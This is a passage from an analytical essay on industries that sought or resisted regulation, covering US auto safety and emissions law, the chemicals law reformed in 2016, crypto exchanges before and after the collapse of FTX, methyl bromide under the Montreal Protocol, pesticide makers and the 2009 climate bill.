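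For ordinary cars, the industry favoured the Vehicle Equipment Safety Commission, a compact through which states could agree on common standards. Congress had authorised the compact in 1958, and most states had joined by 1966. It could in principle have prevented differing state rules without a federal regulator. Nader told senators that a foundation financed by carmakers was paying to promote the compact, which he called a "wholly unnecessary interlayer" between the states and Washington.

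The industry supported state authority, but not for every state that wanted to use it. According to Public Citizen's *As Auto Safety Agency Turns 40, Challenges Remain*, when Iowa considered regulating cars, executives told its legislators that only the federal government could regulate manufacturing. Nader founded Public Citizen, so the source is hostile to the industry. But the tactic would have made sense for a company that wanted no regulation, because it could tell Congress to leave the matter to the states and tell the states to leave it to Congress.

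States had some power over car design. Howard Pyle, head of the National Safety Council, told the Senate that carmakers had adopted seat belts mainly because states had passed laws requiring them.

### The hearings of 1966

About 49,000 Americans died on the roads in 1965. At first the large manufacturers blamed the deaths on drivers and bad roads, according to the Association of Centers for the Study of Congress. On 2 March 1966 President Lyndon Johnson sent Congress a bill that would have allowed federal officials to set safety standards for cars but not required them to. That month the public learned that GM had hired private detectives to look for damaging information about Nader. GM's president apologised to a Senate subcommittee on national television.

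In April John Bugas, a Ford vice-president speaking for the industry, offered senators an alternative to the bill. Carmakers would police themselves through a board of four company presidents and an outside chairman. He said they would have pooled their safety research earlier but had feared antitrust prosecution. Time reported that the committee's chairman answered the next day by reading out a letter from the Justice Department's antitrust chief, who wrote that the law did not prevent companies from developing safety devices together. He added that his department was investigating the carmakers for cooperating "to suppress, not to promote" devices that cleaned exhaust.

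The industry also proposed amendments, including one that would have made the federal government work through the states' compact. The Justice Department said this would delay new safety devices and leave their timing largely to the industry. President Johnson told a group of governors that the alternative to federal standards was "50 different standards for 50 different states". Manufacturers often use this argument to ask for a federal law, but Johnson used it against them.

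Senators strengthened the weak bill by requiring the government to set standards, with the first due by the end of January 1967. The Senate passed the bill 76 to 0 in June, and the House passed its own version unanimously in August.

In April the carmakers' spokesman was still offering self-policing. By the time Johnson signed the law on 9 September, the companies said they supported it as long as the government was "reasonable" about the standards. Time's *Autos Set for Safety* said they had changed their position "only after finding that they were fighting a losing battle". Bugas now called the law "constructive legislation", although a trade paper's headline that month said it had stripped the industry of its freedom.

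The trust motive explains little of this change, because customers were still buying cars. Carmakers sold 846,710 cars in March 1966, a record for any month. The exception was GM's Corvair, the main target of Nader's book, whose sales were running 30 to 40 percent below the previous year's. Buyers knew which car to avoid and could buy a Ford, or even another Chevrolet, instead. Toy buyers in 2007 could not so easily tell safe products from dangerous ones.

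### What the manufacturers got from the 1966 law

An industry that supports a law late can still gain some influence over its details. The Senate committee dropped criminal penalties for individual executives at the industry's request, according to The Press (1966), a New Zealand newspaper. It also capped fines for a related series of violations at $400,000, which a company would reach after 400 faulty cars at $1,000 each. In the spring of 1966 GM had recalled 1.5 million cars to fit a splash plate, at a cost of $3 million. If a violation affected that many cars, the maximum fine would be about 27 cents a car, compared with $2 a car for the repair. But a court could also stop a company from selling the cars, so relying on the low fine would have been foolish.

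The *National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966* required federal officials to base the first standards on existing ones. Every standard had to be "practicable", and a company could challenge it in a federal appeals court within 60 days. The industry had wanted the states' compact at the centre of the system, but the Act only required officials to consult it.

The law did give manufacturers uniformity. Once a federal standard was in effect, a state could not keep or adopt a different one for "the same aspect of performance". A state could still adopt an identical standard, regulate aspects that no federal standard covered, and set stricter standards for cars it bought for its own use. Congress also said that meeting a federal standard did not protect a company from liability under common law, so an injured driver could still sue.

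The carmakers' approval of the law did not last long. The industry hired Thomas Mann, a former senior diplomat and a friend of Johnson's, at about $100,000 a year to represent it while officials drafted the standards. Before the end of 1966, Henry Ford II called many of the temporary standards "unreasonable, arbitrary and technically unfeasible" and warned that the company might have to close.

### Smog and the Californian exception

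The same companies had already asked for federal rules on exhaust fumes. California, which had the worst smog of any state, passed a law that would require exhaust controls once the state had approved suitable devices. Manufacturers said they could not be ready before the 1967 models. In 1964 California approved devices from independent companies, so carmakers would have to buy a rival's equipment for their 1966 models or make their own. They soon found that they could make their own in time. The Justice Department sued them in 1969 for conspiring to delay the technology, and they settled without admitting that they had.

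Other states, including New York, were by then considering exhaust rules too. In Elliott, Ackerman and Millian's account, this prospect led the industry to drop its opposition to federal control. The Motor Vehicle Air Pollution Control Act of 1965 authorised national exhaust standards, and the first ones, for 1968 models, were close to what California already required. The manufacturers were willing to meet roughly the strictest existing rule in all fifty states, which suggests they cared about uniformity. They may also have expected later federal standards to tighten more slowly than California's.

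The Air Quality Act of 1967 barred states from setting their own standards, which the 1965 law had not clearly done. The industry wanted the ban to cover every state, but California's members of Congress insisted on an exemption. John Dingell, a congressman from Michigan, got a House committee to weaken the exemption, but the Californians restored it on the House floor. The act let California keep stricter standards than the rest of the country if it obtained a federal waiver, which officials could refuse only on limited grounds.

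Congress later let other states choose between the two sets of standards. Engel's *Harnessing the Benefits of Dynamic Federalism in Environmental Law* presents this arrangement as a model for sharing power with states. A state can't write a third standard, so a carmaker never needs more than two versions of a car to meet exhaust limits, and it needs only one if it builds every car to California's standard.

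Decades later Dingell was still arguing for preemption. He and another congressman, Rick Boucher, presented it as politically necessary for getting a climate law through Congress. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Cooperative Federalism and Climate Change*, a reply from advocates of stronger regulation, objects that companies almost always complain of a patchwork when state rules are tougher than federal law, and concludes that their real aim is weaker regulation. The observation is probably right, but a company that cared only about uniformity would behave the same way, because a state rule weaker than the federal one never forces it to build a second version of its product. A better test is whether the industry will accept one national rule at the level of the strictest state, as carmakers more or less did in 1965.

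Carmakers have since been less consistent. In July 2019, while the Trump administration was trying to end California's power to set its own greenhouse gas standards for cars, Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed to a compromise with the state. That October, GM, Toyota and Fiat Chrysler joined the lawsuit over that power on the administration's side. GM withdrew in November 2020, less than three weeks after Joe Biden won the election, and the other two followed in early 2021. GM seems to have changed its position because it expected to deal with a different government, not because of new technical evidence, as a firm with an insurance motive would.

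California's next rule was harder for carmakers to comply with. It required electric and other zero-emission vehicles to make up a growing share of new car sales, reaching 100 percent in 2035, and about a dozen states adopted it. A sales quota strengthens the patchwork argument because a company can't meet it by designing one car for the whole country. It has to sell enough electric cars in each state that adopted the rule, even where few people want them. The industry's main association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, asked Congress to block the rule.

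In June 2025 President Trump signed resolutions that cancelled the federal waivers for this rule and two truck rules. California and ten other states sued the same day, arguing that Congress had used a procedure meant for federal regulations and that a waiver is not a regulation. California can still apply for waivers, but the resolutions bar the federal government from granting substantially the same ones again without a new law. If the resolutions stand, Congress's votes on these particular waivers will have given carmakers much of what they failed to get in 1967.

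### Two decades of fighting airbags

Carmakers said in 1966 that they would support reasonable standards, but they spent much of the next two decades fighting one of the most important, a requirement for passive restraints, which are airbags or other devices that protect people without any action on their part. When federal officials proposed the requirement in 1969, few Americans wore seat belts, and officials had little hope of changing that quickly.

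GM at first differed from its competitors by selling about 10,000 cars with airbags in the mid-1970s, but it then joined the rest of the industry in trying to defeat the requirement. In a letter to the White House budget office, it urged the government to drop the requirement, citing the "sharp economic impediment" to the car market's recovery. Like Ford in 1956, GM had taken safety precautions voluntarily and was free to stop. It did not ask the government to make its competitors install airbags.

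The government issued a requirement in 1977, and the Reagan administration cancelled it in 1981, before it took effect. Insurers, which pay for injuries, challenged the cancellation. The Supreme Court ruled for them in 1983, writing that the car industry had "waged the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag and lost".

In 1984, Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole issued a rule requiring carmakers to phase in airbags or automatic seat belts. The requirement would lapse if states with two-thirds of the population made people wear ordinary belts by April 1989. Carmakers had earlier asked the federal government to protect them from state exhaust rules, but they now paid for a campaign to pass state belt laws so that they could avoid the federal requirement. Many states passed belt laws, which saved lives, but too few of the laws met Dole's conditions, so the federal requirement survived.

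By then some companies had found that buyers would pay for safety. Chrysler, under its chairman Lee Iacocca, put driver's airbags in all the cars it built in the United States for 1990 and advertised them heavily. In 1991 Congress required airbags in every new car by the 1998 model year, and met little of the old resistance. The requirement was now close to what carmakers were already doing.

### A promise about brakes

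Automatic emergency braking uses cameras or radar to detect an obstacle and applies the brakes if the driver does not. In March 2016, twenty carmakers that together held more than 99 percent of the American market promised to make it standard on nearly all new cars by September 2022. Almost no carmakers remained outside the agreement to free-ride on it, the problem that had weakened the chemical industry's code. Federal officials and an insurers' safety institute published the companies' progress, and by the end of 2023 all twenty had kept the promise.

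But the promise was modest, because a system could qualify by reducing the car's speed by 10 miles per hour in one of two tests, which began at 12 and 25 miles per hour. In 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which enforces the 1966 law, issued a much stricter standard for cars built from September 2029. It required a car to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles per hour and to detect pedestrians day and night. The agency estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives a year.

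The Alliance for Automotive Innovation sued in January 2025, three days before President Trump took office. It said it supported the technology, but no affordable system could reliably avoid every collision the rule covered. It also said systems that tried might brake without warning and cause rear-end crashes. The objection has legal force because the 1966 law requires standards to be practicable.

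The objection may be technically correct, and NHTSA's estimate of lives saved can't show whether it is. The lawsuit is also consistent with the 2016 promise, because the rule required much more than the companies had promised. All twenty had kept that promise, so they had no careless rival left for a federal rule to constrain, and the rule could bring them little except new costs.

### A chemicals law too weak to keep states out

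The chemical industry spent more than thirty years under a federal law that required little of it. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 covers chemicals in everyday products and industrial processes, except those covered by other laws, such as pesticides, drugs and food additives. It allowed about 62,000 chemicals already in use to stay on the market without testing. To restrict one, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to show that it posed an unreasonable risk and choose the "least burdensome" way of dealing with that risk.

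The EPA's attempt to ban asbestos showed how hard this was. The agency spent ten years preparing a ban on most uses, which it issued in 1989. In 1991 a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban, partly because the agency had not shown that milder measures would fail. The EPA did not try to ban another existing chemical under the same powers for more than two decades. By GAO's count, it had restricted only five existing chemicals in the law's first thirty years.

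The Act's weakness became a problem for companies because its preemption clause generally displaced state restrictions on a chemical only after the EPA had acted on that chemical. The EPA hardly ever acted, so states were free to set their own restrictions. California had required warnings about chemicals that cause cancer or birth defects since the 1980s. In 2008 Maine and Washington passed laws on chemicals in children's products, and other states began to ban individual substances, such as flame retardants and bisphenol A (BPA), an ingredient of hard plastic.

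Foreign rules and large retailers added to the pressure. Under a European Union law that took effect in 2007, companies had to supply safety data on chemicals to keep selling them. American exporters had to produce data for Europe that their own government had never requested. Wal-Mart and Toys "R" Us announced in 2008 that they would stop selling baby bottles made with BPA, and in 2013 Wal-Mart asked suppliers to remove about ten chemicals from household products and cosmetics.

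In an odd case, the chemical industry asked for a ban on BPA in baby bottles after it had already lost that market. American manufacturers had stopped using BPA in the bottles by 2011, but state legislatures were still debating bans. The American Chemistry Council asked the Food and Drug Administration to withdraw its permission for the use, and the agency did so in 2012. The Council maintained that BPA was safe and said it wanted to end confusion about whether bottles still contained it. The industry also hoped that legislators would turn their attention elsewhere.

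The Council had published principles for reforming the 1976 law in August 2009, after the states, the EU and the retailers had all begun to act. That timing fits an insurance motive, but the industry also had a trust motive. Even if Congress stopped Maine from banning a chemical, Wal-Mart could still refuse to sell it. Only a regulator that shoppers and retailers trusted could change that, so the industry needed the EPA to become at least somewhat stronger.

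### The bargain of 2016

Negotiations took another seven years, and preemption was the hardest part. Frank Lautenberg, a Democratic senator who had tried for years to strengthen the law, agreed on a bill with the Republican David Vitter in 2013, shortly before he died. Several state attorneys general objected that the bill would displace state laws too easily. In March 2015 Senator Barbara Boxer of California pointed out that the file properties of a draft of a later version named the American Chemistry Council. The Council and the bill's sponsor denied that the Council had written the bill. The file properties suggest that the Council had handled the text before many senators had seen it, but they can't prove who wrote it, because people edit and pass on old documents.

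The House passed the final bill by 403 votes to 12, and President Obama signed it in June 2016. Each side gave something up:

| Question | 1976 law | After 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals already on sale | No duty to review them | EPA must review them, starting with the highest priorities |
| Test for a restriction | Unreasonable risk, by the least burdensome means | Unreasonable risk, judged without regard to cost |
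| New chemicals | Could go on sale if EPA did nothing | EPA must reach a finding on safety first |
| New state restrictions | Allowed unless EPA had acted | Paused during many EPA reviews, then displaced for whatever EPA has covered |

The law kept California's warning law and state restrictions already in place by April 2016. States can still require companies to report what their products contain, and they can apply for waivers. Critics most disliked the pause on new state restrictions. Once the EPA has set the scope of its review of a high-priority chemical, a state generally can't impose a new restriction on it until the review ends, which may take three years or more. A state that thinks the chemical is dangerous has to wait, even though the federal government has not yet done anything to protect people from it.

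The companies got less uniformity than a simple ceiling on state rules would have given them. The EPA reviews chemicals one at a time, and its decisions displace state restrictions only for the uses and risks it has considered. States have since passed broad bans on products containing PFAS, a family of thousands of long-lasting chemicals used in non-stick pans and waterproof clothing. The EPA would have had to do a great deal of work on PFAS before it could displace those laws.

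This gives chemical companies some interest in a fast EPA, because delays give states more time and reason to act, but a faster EPA may also restrict chemicals that companies want to sell. They have complained that it misses its 90-day deadline for reviewing new chemicals, which keeps products off the market, while challenging its methods for judging old ones. The 2016 law also gave companies a chance to renegotiate it, because it let the EPA charge them fees towards the cost of its reviews for only ten years, until the end of September 2026. Supporters of the law needed Congress to pass another bill to extend the fees, and companies could ask for changes in return.

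## Asking for a regulator in order to look safe: cryptocurrency exchanges before FTX failed

Carmakers and chemical companies wanted one federal rulebook instead of many state ones. American cryptocurrency exchanges wanted that too, but in 2021 they could not be sure which federal agency regulated most of what they sold. Coinbase, the largest American exchange, and FTX, a fast-growing rival, campaigned for new rules. Sam Bankman-Fried, FTX's co-founder, was one of the industry's best-known advocates of regulation until November 2022, when FTX went bankrupt and its customers learned that it had been using their money.

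### No settled law and no single regulator

A cryptocurrency exchange is a company where people buy, sell and usually store digital tokens such as Bitcoin. A token that is a security, like a share in a company, falls under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and one that is a commodity, like gold, falls under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). But in the cash market for tokens, the CFTC could only punish fraud and manipulation, as Patel notes in *CFTC Chair Behnam Urges Congress to Act on Digital Assets*. It had no power to license the exchanges or tell them how to look after customers' property.

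Whether a token is a security often depends on a test from a 1946 Supreme Court case about citrus groves. In its October 2021 *Digital Asset Policy Proposal*, Coinbase complained that nobody could predict the result. It added that a token classed as a security could not trade on a stock exchange or pass through ordinary brokers, so a company that accepted the label still had nowhere to sell its token. Exchanges also needed money-transfer licences from the states, and New York had its own special licence. Coinbase had an interest in making the law sound unworkable, but the CFTC's chairman, Rostin Behnam, who wanted more power for his agency, also called it a patchwork.

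Exchanges based abroad could offer more tokens and riskier bets, and some served Americans anyway. Binance, the largest in the world, pleaded guilty in 2023 to running an unlicensed money-transmitting business and to breaking American sanctions and anti-money-laundering laws. An American exchange that turned away risky business therefore had some of the same complaints as the exporters who could not pay bribes after 1977. FTX was in both positions, since it ran its main exchange from the Bahamas and served Americans through a smaller affiliate, FTX US.

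### Coinbase asks for a different rulebook

Coinbase proposed that Congress write a separate law for digital assets and put a single federal regulator in charge, with an industry body under it to do the detailed supervision. The new rules would let one company trade tokens, store them, settle the trades, and borrow and lend. In the stock market, different firms usually do these jobs. Coinbase argued that this separation was left over from the days of paper records, and that a system that settles trades in minutes carries less risk. Faster settlement does reduce the risk that a buyer or seller fails to deliver, but not the risk that a company will use its customers' tokens for itself. That is easier to do if the company storing the tokens also trades and lends.

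Gilsenan points out in *Coinbase Proposes a New Regulator to Oversee Digital Assets* that Coinbase made its proposal less than a month after its chief executive attacked the SEC on Twitter. The agency had warned the company that it might sue over a planned lending product. That timing suggests an insurance motive, though Coinbase would also have benefited from a law built around the all-in-one exchange it already ran.

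In July 2022 Coinbase asked the SEC itself, in its *Petition for Rulemaking* (2022), to write rules for securities in digital form, including how to identify which tokens were securities. *Coinbase files legal challenge to push SEC to write rules on crypto* (Lang, 2023) reports that the company disclosed that same month that the SEC was investigating, among other things, how it chose which tokens to list. *Industry Ratchets Up Pressure on SEC Asking for Crypto Regulation* (Ho, 2022) reports that by 22 August almost 1,700 people and organisations had signed a form letter supporting the petition, but only four had written their own letters. The support therefore looks more organised than spontaneous.

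Gary Gensler, the SEC's chairman, answered that clear rules already existed and companies should follow them. A company that asks for new rules is also claiming that the existing ones don't fit, which is a useful claim if it expects a lawsuit. In March 2023 Coinbase disclosed that SEC staff meant to recommend enforcement action against it, and in April it went to court to force an answer to its petition. The SEC eventually refused the request as "unwarranted", according to Blockworks' *SEC denies Coinbase's petition for rulemaking*.

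Coinbase was asking for different rules from the ones the SEC wanted to enforce against it, not necessarily stricter ones. It may still have been sincere, since a company can be in trouble with a regulator because the law really is unclear.

### The bill that FTX backed

In February 2022, Bankman-Fried made his case in testimony to the Senate Agriculture Committee, which oversees the CFTC. In August the committee's senior Democrat and Republican, Debbie Stabenow and John Boozman, introduced the *Digital Commodities Consumer Protection Act of 2022*. It would have given the CFTC exclusive authority over trade in "digital commodities", a category that included Bitcoin and Ether but excluded securities. A company worried about the SEC had an obvious reason to prefer the CFTC, and Boozman told reporters that the industry "almost universally" did, according to Blockworks.

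Exchanges, brokers, dealers and companies that stored tokens would all have had to register with the CFTC. The main duties were substantial, but each left something open:

| Subject | Duty in the bill | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' property | Account for it separately and never mix it with the company's own assets | The CFTC could allow companies to lend out customers' tokens |
| Affiliated companies | Have safeguards against conflicts of interest, including with affiliates that trade on the exchange | The CFTC would decide whether to require legal separation |
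| New tokens | List only those that are hard to manipulate | The exchange would certify this itself, and the CFTC could object |
| Supervision | Keep records open to inspection and certify a yearly compliance report under penalty of law | No minimum number of inspections |
| State law | Obey state laws against fraud | Federal registration would replace state licensing |

The bill also charged registered companies fees to pay for their supervision. Meatpackers fought a similar fee in 1906, so FTX's willingness to accept one counts slightly in its favour.

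The bill also had support from outside the industry. *Statement by Todd Phillips* (Phillips, 2022) endorsed it on behalf of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research group that had no exchange to protect. Phillips was what Yandle calls a Baptist, someone who supports regulation on moral grounds rather than for profit.

Much of the opposition came from people who worked on decentralised finance, or DeFi. On DeFi platforms such as Uniswap, people trade with one another through software that runs on a blockchain, and no company needs to hold their tokens. Critics said such a system could not comply with the bill, which would therefore effectively end DeFi in the United States and entrench centralised exchanges, as CoinDesk's *The 'SBF Bill'* (2022) explains.

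The bill's text gave its critics grounds for concern. It defined a trading facility broadly enough that it might cover software, and required every such facility to provide "a centralized market" and appoint a chief compliance officer who reports to the board or the senior officer. Software has no centralized market or compliance officer. The bill did protect people who only validate transactions, and a regulator might have read the definition narrowly. The critics also had an interest in keeping part of the market outside the rules. But the bill would probably have burdened FTX much less than Uniswap, as we would expect if FTX supported it to gain an advantage.

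The quarrel became public in October 2022, after someone leaked a later draft of the bill. Bankman-Fried published voluntary standards for the industry, which included compliance with American sanctions, and then debated them for two hours with Erik Voorhees, the founder of the token-trading service ShapeShift. He argued that regulation was coming and that the industry had to decide what it would give up, according to The Defiant's *SBF Defends Regulation Proposals in Two-Hour Debate*. He also said that DeFi code should remain free and that he expected the bill to leave it alone. Fintech Nexus reported that critics accused Coinbase, too, of favouring centralised exchanges.

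### November 2022

Bankman-Fried also owned Alameda Research, a hedge fund that traded on FTX. In early November, doubts about Alameda's finances led FTX's customers to withdraw their money, and FTX soon ran out. It filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and Bankman-Fried resigned. Alameda had been using FTX customers' money. Fortune's *Sam Bankman-Fried's big interview was a train wreck even by crypto standards* (2022) recounts a public interview that month in which the journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin compared this to a bank teller speculating with deposits and intending to put them back. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

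Days after FTX went bankrupt, Kelsey Piper of Vox asked Sam Bankman-Fried in Twitter messages whether his campaign for better regulation had been "pretty much just PR". CoinMarketCap's *Sam Bankman-Fried Trashes Regulators, Ethics and the Last Shreds of His Reputation* reports that he answered "Yeah, just PR", swore about regulators and claimed they "don't protect customers at all". After Vox published the exchange, he said he had not meant the messages to be public and that regulators had an impossible job.

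White warns in *Everything Sam Bankman-Fried is doing* that everything Bankman-Fried did after the collapse was an attempt to stay out of prison. That is a good reason to doubt his excuses, but a weaker reason to doubt his "just PR" remark, which did him no good and which he seems to have thought was private. Still, he had just lost his company and may have been exaggerating his own cynicism. Publicity also can't fully explain his support for the bill, which would have given FTX a secure legal position in the American market and made life harder for its decentralised competitors. He could have wanted those advantages as well as the good publicity.

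### Cheap promises and expensive ones

Suppose two exchanges each owe their customers $10 billion. One has all of it, but the other has secretly lent $8 billion to its founder's hedge fund. Each spends $20 million campaigning for a law that would take effect in three years. The campaigns make them look equally responsible, and the dishonest exchange has three years to replace the missing money. Now suppose a regulator offers to send accountants next week to count the customers' assets. The visit might cost the honest exchange $1 million, but it would put the dishonest one out of business. The regulator can therefore learn something from how each exchange responds to the offer that it couldn't learn from their campaigns.

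FTX was in roughly the position of the dishonest exchange. Its support for regulation was expensive, since Bankman-Fried was the fourth-largest political donor in the United States, according to Blockworks' *Sam Bankman-Fried Backtracks on Crypto Regulatory Framework*. The donations bought access and goodwill without requiring FTX to change anything it was doing with customers' money, whereas an immediate limit on how it stored that money would have required a change.

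The check must be able to find what an exchange hides, however. FTX's outside auditors approved its 2021 accounts, but the executive who took over the bankrupt company said he had substantial concerns about them. An auditor who is hired by the company and sees only the books it shows may miss a secret loan to an affiliate. Toy makers had a similar problem in 2007, when they tested the first batch of a toy and somebody later changed the paint. A useful test of an exchange would compare the tokens it holds with everything it owes, cover its affiliates and come with little warning.

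FTX's case shows only that a regulator can't infer a firm's current conduct from the laws it says it would welcome. It doesn't follow that firms that ask for regulation are usually hiding something. Coinbase made similar requests and did not collapse.

### Would the bill have caught the fraud?

FTX arguably took a risk by supporting the bill. The bill would have made it unlawful to use customers' property as if it belonged to the exchange or anyone else, which is exactly what FTX was doing, so Bankman-Fried was campaigning for a law that might have exposed him. *'We can't regulate this out of existence'* (Schwartz, 2022) reports that Stabenow blamed the collapse on an "alarming lack of internal controls". Her committee called its December hearing on FTX *Why Congress Needs to Act*.

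The best evidence for this view is LedgerX, a derivatives exchange that FTX bought in 2021 and that Behnam cited in his testimony at the hearing. The CFTC already supervised LedgerX, which had to keep customers' property separate. It stayed solvent and out of the bankruptcy, although it had the same owner as the exchanges that failed. But LedgerX is only one example, and it was a small business with little money worth taking.

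But the bill would very likely have come too late to catch this fraud, even if Congress had passed it the day it was introduced. FTX failed three months after the senators introduced it, and prosecutors dated the misuse of customers' money back to 2019. None of the bill's new duties would have applied until the CFTC's final rule on registration took effect, and the section on exchanges set no deadline for writing that rule.

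Another obstacle was that most of the missing money belonged to customers of the Bahamian exchange, which officially did not accept Americans. The bill excluded activities abroad unless they had a foreseeable and significant effect in the United States, involved dealing with Americans or broke rules against evasion. The CFTC could have argued that FTX's activities had such an effect, but it would have had to win that argument before its inspectors saw the Bahamian exchange's accounts.

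Banning the misuse of customers' money would not necessarily have exposed it. Taking the money was already fraud, and someone willing to commit it might also have signed a false compliance report, so inspectors would have had to look for a shortfall themselves. With enough staff, they might well have found one at an exchange that had registered, so the custody rules were worth having. Bankman-Fried could still support them in 2022 without much fear, because they were years away and might never apply to his main business.

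The bill died when that Congress ended in January 2023.

### A stablecoin law, and a stalled bill for everything else

Congress did pass a narrower law, the GENIUS Act, which President Trump signed on 18 July 2025. It regulates payment stablecoins, tokens that an issuer promises to redeem at a fixed value, usually a dollar. Issuers must hold safe assets worth at least as much as the tokens they have sold, and an accounting firm must examine their report on those reserves every month. These requirements are much closer to a count of customers' assets than anything FTX volunteered for. The law takes effect by January 2027.

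Exchanges and most other tokens still have no equivalent. The CLARITY Act, which would divide authority between the SEC and the CFTC, passed the House by 294 votes to 134 in July 2025. It failed in the Senate on 15 September 2026 by 49 votes to 50, short of the 60 it needed to proceed, according to MeriTalk's *Barr Looks to SEC, CFTC to Advance Crypto Regulation*. *Pass the framework, test the restrictions* (Castro and Kim, 2026) reports that the bill's sponsors had made 126 substantive changes and that large financial companies such as BlackRock and Fidelity still supported it. Democratic negotiators said they blocked it because it did not settle ethical questions about Trump's cryptocurrency holdings.

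The industry's reason for wanting a statute had also changed since 2022. By 2026 the SEC and the CFTC had leaders friendly to cryptocurrency, and in August the SEC had proposed exemptions from its registration rules. The German article *Krypto-Gesetz CLARITY Act gescheitert* reports that Christopher Giancarlo, a former CFTC chairman, said the industry mainly wanted the law to prevent a return of the Biden administration's hostility. He was glad the bill had failed, because he thought the agencies already had enough power. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, had argued in August that only a statute would last, since a later administration could withdraw an agency's rules. On either view, the companies wanted protection from future regulators, and such a law binds the government at least as much as the exchanges.

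In December 2026 Andy Barr, a Republican senator-elect, urged the two agencies to write their own rules modeled on the failed bill. A new version of the bill would have to go through the Senate Banking Committee, whose likely next chair was Elizabeth Warren, one of the industry's best-known critics.

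## What separates industries that asked for rules from those that fought them

Historians notice the meatpackers and the toy makers because those industries asked for rules. Industries that oppose regulation attract less curiosity because people expect opposition. Suppose a hundred industries faced the threat of a harsh law, and ten asked for a milder one while ninety fought. Someone who studied only the ten would find a threat in every case and might conclude that threats produce support. Looking at industries that refused, and at studies that count firms on both sides, helps avoid this mistake.

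### Strawberries and the ozone treaty

Methyl bromide is a gas that farmers put into soil to kill pests before planting, and it destroys ozone. In the mid-1990s, the Montreal Protocol's scientists estimated that ending its use by 2001 would do more for the ozone layer than any other step still available. The United States used about 25,000 tonnes in 1991, almost 40 percent of the world total. Florida tomatoes and California strawberries accounted for about half of US use.

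American methyl bromide producers and the farmers who used it were in a position similar to DuPont's in 1986. The Clean Air Act required the country to give up methyl bromide within about a decade, while foreign competitors had no such deadline. DuPont had supported a treaty, but the methyl bromide companies and their customers fought restrictions at home and abroad. France and Israel, which had their own producers, opposed any international limit.

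DuPont expected to sell the replacements for CFCs, but the makers of methyl bromide had "no business interest in alternatives", according to Jonathan Banks, who co-chaired the treaty's technical committee on the chemical. The committee included some of these makers, and its members argued for years about whether the alternatives worked. In 1998 it reported that alternatives existed for 95 percent of uses.

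American farmers worried about losing sales to strawberry growers in Europe and China. American exporters had made the same complaint about the bribery law, but the farmers could get equal terms with their competitors more easily, by delaying the American phase-out of methyl bromide. That gave them less reason to ask for stricter rules abroad. In 1997 governments agreed that industrialised countries would stop using methyl bromide by 2005, and the United States then postponed its own deadline from 2001 to match.

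They also benefited from the wording of the exemptions. A country could keep using CFCs after the deadline only for purposes "critical for health, safety or the functioning of society". For methyl bromide, the government requesting the exemption had to find that going without the chemical would cause "a significant market disruption". Strawberry growers could meet this test more easily, because a ban can disrupt the strawberry market without stopping society from functioning. Economists at the University of California, Davis, in work funded by the California Strawberry Commission, estimated that a ban would hurt some growers and help their competitors. Other economists judged the phase-out worthwhile for society and put the growers' costs at a fraction of the American government's estimate.

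In 2003 the American delegation warned the other governments that refusing its request would undermine the treaty. They eventually allowed American growers almost 10,000 tonnes for 2005, the year use was supposed to end. By 2009 the United States had over 90 percent of the world's exemptions.

The lack of a profitable substitute for methyl bromide probably explains much of the difference from CFCs, but the farmers who used it also had strong support in Congress, and campaigners put less pressure on the government than they had over CFCs. Halons, which are used to fight fires, further complicate the explanation because producers in industrialised countries stopped making them before they stopped making CFCs, even though companies had not fully developed chemical replacements. Users had large stocks and had been releasing much of the gas when there was no fire. A ban can therefore succeed without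 a profitable substitute if customers can manage without new supplies.

### Companies that turn against their own products

Some pesticide makers have asked regulators to restrict chemicals they invented. In 2002 Syngenta sued the EPA for failing to ban a pesticide that Syngenta had once patented and sold exclusively. *For Safety or Profit?* (Perlman 2019) explains why a company might do this. When a patent expires, competitors can sell cheap copies, and a ban removes the copies along with the original. Suppose an old pesticide earns its inventor $2 million a year, and the company's newer, patented one earns $10 million. If the newer one would earn $15 million once farmers could no longer buy the old one, a ban would leave the company $3 million a year better off.

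Perlman tracked American limits on pesticide residues in food from 1996 to 2015 and companies' petitions to change them. According to Princeton SPIA's *Pesticide Companies Leverage Regulations for Financial Gains* (2019), companies' financial interests explained a significant part of the changes, even after she accounted for the pesticides' main safety characteristics. Companies also lobbied for stricter limits on their own less profitable products. Congressional testimony showed that the more innovative companies had earlier lobbied for a regulatory system that made it easier to remove old pesticides.

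*Regulating Risk* (2023), Perlman's later book, attributes this pattern to what companies know rather than to their political power. When American regulators re-examine older pesticides, the makers know more about the products than the regulators do. A company can supply evidence against a product it wants off the market, or withhold evidence that might have kept it on. Regulators would normally trust a company that admits its product is dangerous, because the admission seems to go against the company's interests, but it may not if the company wants the product withdrawn.

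The older pesticides may also have been more dangerous in ways that Perlman's safety measures missed, so the companies' self-interest doesn't show that the stricter limits were wrong. But such limits can hurt people outside the industry. According to *Rebecca Perlman, Regulating Risk* (2024), a review of the book, Argentina complained in 2007 that richer countries' residue limits were discriminatory barriers to its farm exports.

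### Who backed the climate bill of 2009

The American Clean Energy and Security Act, usually called Waxman-Markey, would have cut American greenhouse gas emissions to 17 percent below their 2005 level by 2020 by capping emissions and letting companies trade permits to emit. The bill followed a draft from the US Climate Action Partnership, a coalition whose members included the aluminium maker Alcoa, BP, Caterpillar and the electricity company Duke Energy. It divided companies within the same industry. Noranda, one of Alcoa's main American competitors, threatened to move to Mexico if the bill passed.

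Kennard (2020) argues in *The Enemy of My Enemy* that firms like Alcoa backed the bill because it would cost their competitors more. The argument builds on a model of two firms selling the same product. Suppose each sells 4 units at a profit of 4 per unit, earning 16, and every extra unit on the market lowers the price by 1. A rule then adds 1 to the first firm's unit cost and 3 to its rival's. The rival cuts its output, the price rises by about 1.33, and the first firm earns about 18.8. If the rule adds only 1.5 to the rival's unit cost, the first firm earns about 14.7 and would rather have no rule. In this model, a firm gains only if the rule raises its unit cost by less than half as much as its rival's.

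Foreign competitors make the test harder to pass. If the two firms also compete with one foreign firm that the rule does not bind, the supporter's cost must be less than a third of its domestic rival's. With two such foreign firms, it must be less than a quarter. Genovese (2019) similarly argues that polluting firms in trade-exposed industries are less able to absorb climate rules and therefore more sensitive to them.

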